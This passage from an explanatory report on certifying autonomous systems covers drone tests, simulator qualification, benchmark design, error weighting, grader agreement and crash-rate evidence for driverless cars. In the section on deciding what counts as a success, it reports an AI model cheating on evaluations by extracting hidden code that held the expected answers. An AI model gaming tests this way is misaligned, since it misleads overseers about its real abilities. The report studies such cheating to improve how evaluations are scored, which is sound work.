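The University of Massachusetts Lowell and the US Army applied a similar process to small drones in the DECISIVE project. In its second phase, researchers ran over 100 tests of eight drones, using nine test methods for dense urban areas (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025, *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook*). A pilot controlled the drone in most of the tests, so the results reflect the performance of drone and pilot together rather than autonomy alone. The university names the Army's Soldier Center as the sponsor of both phases.

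The tests drew on operators' knowledge mainly through documents. Norton and colleagues based the requirements on Army manuals for urban operations and training, and on a 2019 Army document about equipment for urban areas. They describe no interviews with soldiers. The Army wanted a drone that could, in decreasing order of importance, fly without GPS, avoid collisions, watch from a perch, work in low light and fit through a doorway. Manuals are a reasonable source for the tasks soldiers have to do, but they probably omit the near misses and improvised solutions that soldiers describe in interviews.

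The dimensions for one test came from a training manual, which describes a practice course for squads and platoons with passages one, two and three metres wide. The researchers used such a course at Fort Devens, an Army site in Massachusetts. Each drone had to turn into a passage, fly through it and turn out again. Touching a wall counted as a failure only if the drone crashed and needed a person's help to fly again. The Flyability Elios 2 hit the walls four times in nine flights but completed all nine.

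Several tests used targets from NIST's programme for rescue robots. Each target has five concentric rings, each with a gap, as on some optician's charts. The gaps range from 20 mm to 0.5 mm. The pilot reports which way each gap points, so the result depends on the camera, the radio link, the screen and the pilot's eyes. For one test, the researchers placed 35 targets on and inside a building made of shipping containers and timed how long the pilot took to inspect them all. In another, a drone had to keep a target in view for five seconds while flying in front of a large fan. It got full credit if the pilot's hands were off the controls and half credit if the pilot had to keep correcting its position.

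The table gives results for the five drones that took part in most of the tests. A dash means the researchers could not test the drone or considered testing it unsafe.

| Test | Lumenier Nighthawk V3 | Parrot ANAFI USA | Skydio X2D | Teal Golden Eagle | Vantage Vesper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio range (the site allowed 1,200 m) | 1,200 m | 1,200 m | 1,200 m | – | 700 m |
| Holding position in a 25 mph wind | – | 87.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
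| Ground targets visible from a perch | 33% | 100% | 0% | 89% | 78% |
| Time to inspect the complex building | 11 min | 18 min | 20 min | 18 min | – |
| Average detail seen there (smaller is better) | 19.3 mm | 1.9 mm | 2.8 mm | 7.5 mm | – |
| Flights completed in narrow passages | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 67% |
| Average error of a 3D map | – | 0.64 m | 0.35 m | 0.97 m | 0.14 m |

The ranking changes from test to test. The Skydio flew through every passage without touching a wall and was among the steadiest in the wind, but it saw no targets from the perch because its camera cannot move once the drone has landed. The Lumenier was the fastest around the building but could rarely make out anything smaller than the largest gap, so it would be little help to a soldier looking for a tripwire. The Vesper made the most accurate map, but its radio range was the shortest of the four in the table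 that the researchers could measure.

The map results also depend on the software that turns the drone's video into a map. The errors in the table come from Pix4Dmapper, with which the Teal had the largest error, 0.97 metres. With another program, Farsight, the Teal's error fell to 0.26 metres, slightly less than the Parrot's 0.31, and Farsight could not make a map from the other two drones' video. A buyer needs results for the combination of drone and software that its staff will use.

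In the first phase, the team had tested the same eight drones indoors and underground, with 20 methods and over 230 tests. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a radio test in which the pilot moved further away until walls blocked the signal. The team ran it at two sites, and the Elios 2 and the Parrot were among the best drones at both. The other top drones were the Vesper and the FLIR Black Hornet in the university's building, where most of the walls were drywall, and the Lumenier and the Skydio at an Army training centre built from shipping containers.

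Testers followed the same procedure at both sites, but in different buildings. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) allows any building relevant to the mission, provided that testers report the distances and the number and material of the walls. This makes the test more relevant to each user, but users cannot directly compare scores across sites. A certifying body that wants both relevance and comparable scores could require tests in one standard building and in one chosen by the applicant or buyer.

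The evidence is thin in places. Each drone had three attempts at each passage, and the Black Hornet took part in only one of the nine urban tests. Another drone, the Cleo Dronut, lost its radio link so easily that the pilot flew it from three metres away instead of 110. Norton and colleagues report this difference in distance and warn that software updates may change any of the results. They do not compare the scores with performance on real missions, so the tests' predictive validity is unknown.

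### One mission with a pass mark

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how the ministry and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, compared automatic guidance systems from seven makers in a single scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each maker had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

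This trial tested a whole mission and gave the buyer a clear pass or fail for each maker, whereas DECISIVE tests one ability at a time and sets no overall pass mark. The trial also covered the links between components, which separate tests can miss. But a pass or fail does not show why the seventh maker failed or which of the other six was best. Because the trial used a single scenario, it also provides little evidence of performance in other weather, on other terrain or with other targets.

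Three attempts is also a small sample. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least two hits in three is 3p² − 2p³. A system that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time fails about one trial in ten. This may be acceptable for an army that needs equipment quickly and can watch how it performs in use. A body that certifies a system for years of service would need more attempts and more scenarios. It could use the single mission to decide which systems pass and tests like DECISIVE's to learn why the others failed.

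### Qualifying a simulator

Running all 972 hand-signal combinations many times is practical only in a simulator, but the results are useful only if they match reality. ISO has published a specification for checking this, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes as the first international standard of its kind. It covers how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the hand signals, a tester might check that a simulated arm is as visible to the car's software as a real one, that the simulator's makers record every change, and that nobody uses the simulator's results for rain if it was checked only in dry weather.

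The specification applies only to the simulator, so a car can still fail tests run in a simulator that qualifies. It also does not replace the requirement in a new UN regulation that manufacturers show their test environments are credible. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

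The most direct check is a set of paired runs. The tester runs a test case on the track and records the car's actual speed, the light and the moment the arm went up. The tester then sets up the simulator with those recorded values, runs the same software and compares the results. Suppose the tester does this 40 times:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 30 | 4 | 34 |
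| Fails in simulation | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The simulator and track results agree in 35 of the 40 pairs (87.5%), but most of that agreement comes from easy cases. A simulator that always reported a pass would agree with the track in 31 pairs (77.5%). The car failed nine times on the track, and the simulator missed four of those failures (44%). This miss rate matters more to a certifying body than the overall agreement, because a missed failure might reach the road.

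Nine failures are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 79%. Adding more easy pairs would raise the agreement without narrowing this interval. The tester should instead add pairs in which the car is likely to fail, such as late signals and officers in dark clothing.

The tester should also examine each of the four missed failures. If all four happened at dusk, the simulated light may be the cause, and the tester can restrict the simulator to daytime cases until its makers have corrected it. The tester should then check the correction on new pairs, since the makers could have adjusted the simulator just to reproduce the old ones. Track and simulation results can also agree by accident. For example, the car may fail on the track because it never notices the officer, but fail in simulation because it brakes too late. Comparing when the car first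 slows down, as well as whether it passes, helps reveal such cases.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Paired runs can also correct a simulated pass rate. Suppose the car passes 86% of 10,000 simulated runs. In the 40 pairs, it passed 34 times in simulation and 31 times on the track, a difference of 7.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 78.5%. Its margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 13 for the 40 track runs alone. The 10,000 simulated runs reduce the margin only slightly because the correction is itself uncertain.

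Testers cannot always pair real results with simulated ones, for example when they have track results but no simulation of the same track. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) propose a method that does not need pairs. It produces a statistical "certificate", an interval that contains the true average performance with a chosen probability, here 95%. To find the interval, the method treats each possible pass rate as a claim to bet against.

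For every possible pass rate μ, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and places a bet before each real run. If the run scores y (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), the tester multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ),

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true pass rate, the bets are fair whatever the stake, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester therefore rejects every μ against which the wealth has reached 20. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest pass rate that survives.

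The simulators determine only the stakes. If they predict an average score m with variance v, the boldest stake in Chen and Weng's method is

λ = (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²).

Suppose the tester wants to rule out a pass rate of 50%, and a single simulator predicts 90%. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the stake is 0.4/(0.09 + 0.4²) = 1.6. Each real pass multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and six passes in a row bring it to 34, enough to reject 50%. If the simulator predicts only 60%, the stake is 0.4, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the tester needs 17 passes in a row.

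A simulator that predicts 10% would make the tester bet the wrong way and lose wealth with every pass. The interval would stay very wide but would still contain the true value with at least 95% probability, because only real runs can change the wealth. For the same reason, the tester can check the interval after every run and stop at any time. With several simulators, the method gradually gives more weight to those that best predict the real results.

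The guarantee depends on two conditions. Scores must have known limits, which pass or fail scores already have but measures such as delay need a cap to provide. The real runs must also be independent random draws from the conditions the certificate is meant to cover. The 18 pairwise test cases do not qualify, because the tester chose them for variety. To bound the pass rate in use, the tester has to draw a separate set at random, with dusk and raincoats appearing about as often as they do in service. A random set will contain few of the rarest and most dangerous cases, so it cannot replace the 18 chosen ones.

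Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on records from a humanoid following commands, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a four-legged robot recovering from a push. On average, its intervals were 52% narrower than those from the nine methods they compared it with. They were 32% narrower with up to 30 real runs and only 10% narrower with up to ten, so the method helps least where real runs are scarcest. An interval usually narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so a 32% reduction in width is worth roughly twice as many runs, and a 10% reduction roughly a quarter more.

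### Public and hidden test cases

A benchmark with fixed, public test cases lets everyone compare results. Makers can test their systems before they apply, and outsiders can check the certifying body's work. But makers can also tune their systems to the test, deliberately or not. If every hand-signal test uses the same dummy officer in the same raincoat, a maker can pass by training on pictures of that dummy, without teaching the car anything about police officers. In Fail2Drive, driving systems did markedly worse when a single feature of a familiar route changed.

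Hidden test cases make such tuning harder. Makers need to know what they have to achieve, so the certifying body can publish the scenario, the parameter ranges and the expected result, then draw the exact values on the day of the test. Testers can do the same on a small scale in physical tests. With the ring targets that DECISIVE used, for example, a tester can turn each target before a flight so that the pilot cannot answer from memory.

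Drawing new cases for each applicant makes comparisons less precise. Suppose two cars would each pass 80% of all possible cases, and each is tested on its own random set of 50. About one time in 20, their scores will differ by 16 percentage points or more by chance. Giving both cars the same hidden cases removes some of that luck, since neither gets an easier set, but only if the first applicant does not reveal the cases.

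A certifying body can therefore use both a fixed public set, to compare systems over the years, and a hidden set that it renews after each round. If a maker's new version gains ten points on the public cases but only two on hidden cases of similar difficulty, much of the gain probably comes from tuning to the public cases, provided both sets are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

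Hidden cases lose their value if makers can try them repeatedly. Suppose a maker submits 20 versions of its software, each of which would pass 80% of all possible cases, and the certifying body runs each version on 100 hidden cases. If the versions fail independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, although none is better than the rest. Versions of the same software usually fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the effect without removing it. The certifying body should limit the number of attempts and publish how many each maker used.

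Keeping test cases secret also makes it harder for a maker to challenge a result. A maker whose car fails can reasonably ask for the recording, because the dummy's arm may have gone up late. The certifying body can release the full record of any disputed run, move that test case to the public set and replace it with a new one. Replacing cases requires a steady supply of new ones, which is another reason to keep collecting incident reports and talking to operators after the benchmark is finished.

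## Scoring the results

After the test runs, the certifying body must turn several hundred records into one verdict. It can count all errors equally or weight them by consequence. It can average the scores or set limits that a good average cannot offset, and it can have software or practitioners do the grading. Each choice can change which systems pass, so the body should publish its choices before it sees any results.

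### Weighing errors by consequence

Suppose two programs convert air traffic controllers' spoken instructions into text for a display, and each makes six errors in the same test. All of program A's errors are in formatting, such as "flight level 250" where the display should show "FL250". Program B makes four formatting errors and gets the altitude wrong twice. A simple count ranks them equal. If a formatting error has a weight of 1 and an altitude error a weight of 100, A scores 6 and B scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 100 = 204, where lower is better.

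The order of A and B hardly depends on the figure of 100, though that figure looks arbitrary. If an altitude error has weight w, B scores 4 + 2w, which is more than A's score of 6 whenever w is above 1. The exact weight starts to matter when we add a third program, C, which makes 30 formatting errors and one altitude error.

| Weight of an altitude error | A | B | C | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
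| 1 | 6 | 6 | 31 | B |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 40 | B |
| 26 | 6 | 56 | 56 | Equal |
| 100 | 6 | 204 | 130 | C |

The weights affect the order of two systems only if each makes fewer errors of some kind than the other. B makes 26 fewer formatting errors than C but one more altitude error, so C ranks higher only if an altitude error counts for more than 26 formatting errors. Controllers therefore don't have to agree on an exact weight. The tester can ask whether they would accept 26 extra formatting errors to avoid one wrong altitude. If nearly all say yes, C is better. If they are divided, the tester should report that the order of B and C is unsettled.

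This kind of question works better than a rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the largest ratio between two marks above zero is 10 to 1, so nobody can express a ratio of 100 to 1.

Weighting also makes the total depend on a few rare events. Altitude errors account for 200 of B's 204 points. If A and B were equally prone to such errors and two occurred, the same program would make both half the time by chance. The tester should therefore publish the number of errors of each type next to the weighted total.

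Many scores contain weights that no operator has approved. In the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 points, the same as a car that completes half the route without an infraction.

### Averages and hard limits

Averaging scores lets good results make up for bad ones. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as controllers. They scored about 4.1 out of 5 for brevity and for handling callsigns, the names that identify aircraft, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The average of the three scores is 3.4, so the models would pass a test that required an average of 3 but fail one that required at least 3 in every category. Failing them is closer to the study's conclusion that such models should stay outside the control loop.

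A hard limit can be a minimum score in each category, a maximum number of failures of one kind, or a single event that ends the test, as when a driving examiner has to grab the wheel. The rule that a vehicle be no worse than humans in any domain is also a hard limit. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example. Before the US military fields a system that contains explosives, analysts have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a set limit, typically one in a million or one in ten million. Tests alone cannot establish such a low probability, so analysts also rely on other evidence.

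The more limits a benchmark sets, the more likely a good system is to fail one by chance. With 20 independent limits and a 5% chance of missing each, the system fails at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). It makes sense to reserve hard limits for the few failures that operators consider unacceptable and to average the other scores.

A limit must also specify the number of runs. A program that gets 1% of altitudes wrong has a 61% chance of meeting a limit of no altitude errors in a test of 50 instructions, but less than a 1% chance in a test of 500.

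### The air traffic control benchmark

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied consequence weighting to language models that interpret air traffic control radio. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore led the work, and the team presented it in October 2026 at EMNLP, a language processing conference.

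Controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots read them back so that controllers can catch mistakes. The benchmark has a task for each step. In the first, a model reads 500 transcribed instructions from American and European radio traffic. It must identify each action, such as a climb, and its details, such as the callsign, the altitude and any condition ("after passing RIVER"). Five controllers wrote the reference answers. In the second task, the model judges 1,000 constructed readbacks, 700 of which contain a deliberate error, and rates how dangerous each one is.

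The weights came mainly from a survey of 40 controllers, 30 in China and five each in Singapore and India. The controllers rated how serious it is to miss or misread each kind of detail, from 0 to 10. The researchers turned the average ratings into a few levels: 1.0 for callsigns, runways and altitudes, 0.8 for headings, waypoints and taxiways, 0.5 for conditions, and 0.4 for speeds and radio frequencies.

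The ratings depended partly on how the question was asked. The controllers rated callsigns above headings (8.78 to 7.15) when asked about types of information in general, but they rated a wrong heading as worse than a wrong callsign (8.20 to 7.20) when asked about specific errors. A tester who collects weights should therefore ask in more than one way and check whether the ranking of systems stays the same under each set of weights.

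### The scoring rule

The benchmark scores each action in two ways. The linear score is the share of the total weight that the model recovered. The main score, which the researchers call AR-Geo, is a weighted geometric mean:

AR-Geo = exp(Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of a detail, and mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. The constant ε, 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is approximately ε raised to the power of the share of the weight that the model missed.

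In the paper's worked example, a controller tells a pilot to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower on a certain frequency. The callsign has a weight of 1.0, the heading 0.8, the frequency 0.4 and the tower's name 0.2, for a total of 2.4.

| Detail missed | Share of weight missed | Linear score | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.4/2.4 = 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Heading | 0.8/2.4 = 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

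A model that misses the heading produces an instruction that nobody could carry out, but it still gets two-thirds of the linear score, compared with almost nothing under AR-Geo.

### What the benchmark found

The researchers ran eight models on the first task in April 2026, giving them instructions but no worked examples. They later fine-tuned some smaller models, training them further on examples of the task. The table shows selected results. The standard score, F1, combines precision and recall and weights all details equally. The last column shows the share of instructions for which the model got every action and every required detail right.

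| Model | F1 | Linear | AR-Geo | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.515 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, risk-aware fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.686 | 58.4% |

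Chang and colleagues call the difference between F1 and AR-Geo a "semantic-safety gap" and conclude that standard scores make the models look more reliable than they are. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a smaller study from the same group, had found a similar pattern. The models it tested had high standard scores, but the best risk score was only 0.69 and most were below 0.6.

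Part of the gap comes from the formula, since any omission sharply lowers a geometric mean. The controllers' weights contribute surprisingly little. Applying them to F1 raised GPT-5.4's score slightly, from 0.737 to 0.768. Removing them from AR-Geo lowered its score from 0.541 to 0.530 and left all eight models in the same order. The choice of required details matters far more. Making conditions optional raised GPT-5.4's AR-Geo to 0.713.

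The new score also changes the ranking only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between F1 and AR-Geo across the eight models. A buyer who only wants the best model would choose GPT-5.4 under either score, but a certifying body has to decide whether even the best model is good enough. For that decision, 44% fully correct is more informative than an F1 of 0.737.

Controllers' judgements support the new score. Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs for how well it preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with AR-Geo, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with F1. The researchers also showed controllers pairs of outputs in which the one with more matching text had lost something important. AR-Geo scored the controllers' preferred output higher in 76% of pairs, and F1 did so in 41%.

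A certifying body would still have to change some details before using the score:

- **Formatting errors can count as dangerous ones.** The scoring software requires an exact match, so a model that labels "turn left heading two eight zero" as one phrase loses the heading, even though the number is there. In 93 instructions with a numerical heading, most of the eight models kept the number about 90% of the time or more.
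- **The constant ε affects severity.** Chang and colleagues report that varying it over four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. In the worked example, missing the frequency scores 0.32 if ε is 0.001 and 0.07 if it is 0.0000001.
- **The final score is still an average.** A correct callsign can't make up for a wrong altitude in the same instruction, but perfect answers to other instructions can. The certifying body would need a separate limit on the number of wrong altitudes.

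### The effect of risk-aware fine-tuning

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which penalises all mistakes equally, risk-aware fine-tuning penalises mistakes in altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways more heavily. It raised the AR-Geo of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 0.686, higher than any of the eight models had scored without fine-tuning or worked examples. Some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from training for three passes through the data instead of two.

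The gap narrowed, but F1 was still higher, at 0.772, and the model still got something wrong in about four instructions out of ten. Conditions remained a weak point in both tasks. A model that drops "after passing RIVER" from a climb instruction gets most of the words right, but the aircraft would climb too early.

In the second task, better accuracy sometimes came with more underestimates of danger. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, gave the correct danger level for 94% of readbacks, up from 24%. But it also underestimated the danger of 8%, up from 3%. Before fine-tuning, most of its errors had been overestimates. A certifying body that looked only at accuracy would miss this change, so it needs to count underestimates separately.

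Scores on the first task don't predict these underestimates well either. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus both had an AR-Geo of 0.34 before any fine-tuning, but GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 46% of readbacks and Qwen-Plus in 5%. These percentages apply only to the test, where the researchers deliberately included many errors. Chang and colleagues say even the improved scores are far from what real air traffic control would require.

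### Practitioners as graders

A weighted score can only penalise the faults it includes. The operators who supplied the requirements can also grade the results directly, which costs more but can reveal faults the score misses. The best evidence on how the two methods differ comes from software agents that write code, because automated tests and experienced programmers can judge the same code.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made a first comparison of automated tests and human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the projects' own programmers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of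 their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were not maintainers, the people who decide what enters those projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems in March. It hired four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems with automated tests. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) that AI models had written between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

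The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a percentage of the human one, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

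The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The result applies to models up to September 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI warns that automated tests can also be too strict, because programmers often write them to check one particular solution and a different but valid solution then fails.

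In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work for which no automated test exists. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 for model use per question. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work as if for a leading conference and rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to badly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

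The agents would have passed a test that only checked whether their code ran. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, though rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Before anyone can calculate a score, someone has to decide what to do with a system that passes by breaking the rules. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

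| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

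For certification, METR's standard rule is the safest of the three, because a system that cheated has not shown that it can do the task. The certifying body should choose the rule before testing and report the number of cheating attempts separately. It could also set a hard limit on that number, since a system that gets around the rules of a test may also get around the rules of its job.

The time horizon also depends on whether automated tests or people grade the work. In the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when automated tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, although METR warns that such estimates are less stable than its usual ones.

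### Whether graders are consistent enough

One objection to practitioner grading is that practitioners disagree. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

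Blind grading removes the error that comes from graders knowing who or what produced each result. The tester hides the source, mixes human and machine work, and varies the order. Graders can sometimes still identify the source. METR's maintainers, for example, might have recognised an old patch or a style typical of AI. For driverless cars, graders could watch reconstructed scenes that show only how the vehicles moved, not whether a person or a computer was driving.

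Testers should measure the remaining disagreement and correct it for chance. The usual measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two controllers each grade 100 outputs and each accept 90. They both accept 82, both reject 2 and disagree on 16, so they agree on 84%. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. Each controller rejected ten outputs, but only two were the same, and the rejected outputs matter most for safety. If each had accepted 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.68.

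The NeurIPS figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. Practitioners can do much better when the categories are clear. In the air traffic control benchmark, five controllers reached 0.90 on whether a readback was correct and 0.86 on its danger level. (The measures used there extend kappa to more than two graders and to ordered categories, where a small disagreement counts less than a large one.)

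No statistical rule sets the level of agreement that a certifying body should accept. These results suggest that about 0.8 is achievable, so the body could reasonably require it before letting a single grader decide a safety-critical result. Between 0.6 and 0.8, it could use three graders and take the majority verdict. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Below 0.6, the graders probably understand the criteria differently, so the tester should rewrite the criteria and measure agreement again.

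Software can do some of the grading if testers check it in the same way. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, an automated judge and human graders reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 on 180 outputs, and the software graded more strictly. The study recommends using the automated judge for screening and people for disputed cases. A certifying body should also have people grade a random sample of what the software accepts, because nobody would dispute an error that both the software and the maker missed.

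Graders can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Testers can check for this by slipping in cases with known answers, both good work and bad. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents showed their drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one. Both final papers were poor, so the rejections look correct, but a reviewer that rejected all work, good or bad, would have given the same verdicts.

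## Deciding how much evidence is enough and when it expires

Even when graders agree on every run, the certifier may have too few runs to judge the worst outcomes. Deaths are so rare that a test may never produce one, so the certifier has to decide how long a system must operate without a death before that counts as evidence of safety. It also has to decide how long the evidence stays valid, since the software and the places where it runs keep changing.

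### Bounds from failure-free operation

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a serious event, and such events happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million miles without a serious event, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per million miles. For a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, this "rule of three" gives 3/0.1 = 30 test runs, close to the 29 needed to catch it.

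In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it can expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and has only a 22% chance of having none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Passing shows only that the fleet is no worse than the human average. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

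The national average can also be the wrong standard for a particular city. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports a Waymo study in which drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Scaled by the same factors, the 275 million miles would become about 825 million in Boston and 90 million in Memphis, so a fleet needs fewer miles of evidence in cities where human drivers have more fatal crashes.

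### What the substitutes assume

Few developers can drive such distances before approval, so certifying bodies use less severe events, near misses and simulation. These provide evidence sooner, but using it requires an assumption about how it relates to severe events.

Less severe crashes predict deaths only if the ratio between them is known. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives figures for human drivers in four American urban areas that work out at one involvement in a fatal crash for every 68 in a crash with non-fatal injuries. This ratio may not apply to driverless cars, because they have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human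 drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46.

Using near misses as evidence of crash risk assumes that chance determines which of them become crashes, and that the same proportion do so for people and machines. A car that deliberately passes cyclists at a small but constant distance may record many near misses and no crashes. If the only source of data is the car's own sensors, a car that fails to notice cyclists may record no near misses.

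Simulation adds assumptions about traffic and about every part of the system that the simulator replaces. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate it uses for comparison. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes detection errors. The estimate may also be too high if simulated drivers are more dangerous than real ones, and checking that would require real mileage.

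In another kind of simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions cover only crashes that people have already had, so they would not include a car that drives past a school bus because of a prediction error.

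### Crash comparisons for driverless taxis

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for direct comparisons of injuries and other fairly common outcomes. Teoh and his co-authors made one such comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, presents Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, and the company publishes regular updates on a data page.

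| | Teoh and colleagues | Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo's data page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 127 million, to September 2025 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Comparison group | All drivers in four urban areas, 222 billion miles | All drivers in four counties in 2023 | All drivers of passenger vehicles where Waymo operates |
| Main adjustments | No motorways; minor Waymo incidents removed | Place, time of day and day of week | Place; unreported injury crashes |
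| Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer (60–75%) | – | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer (77–88%) | 82% fewer |
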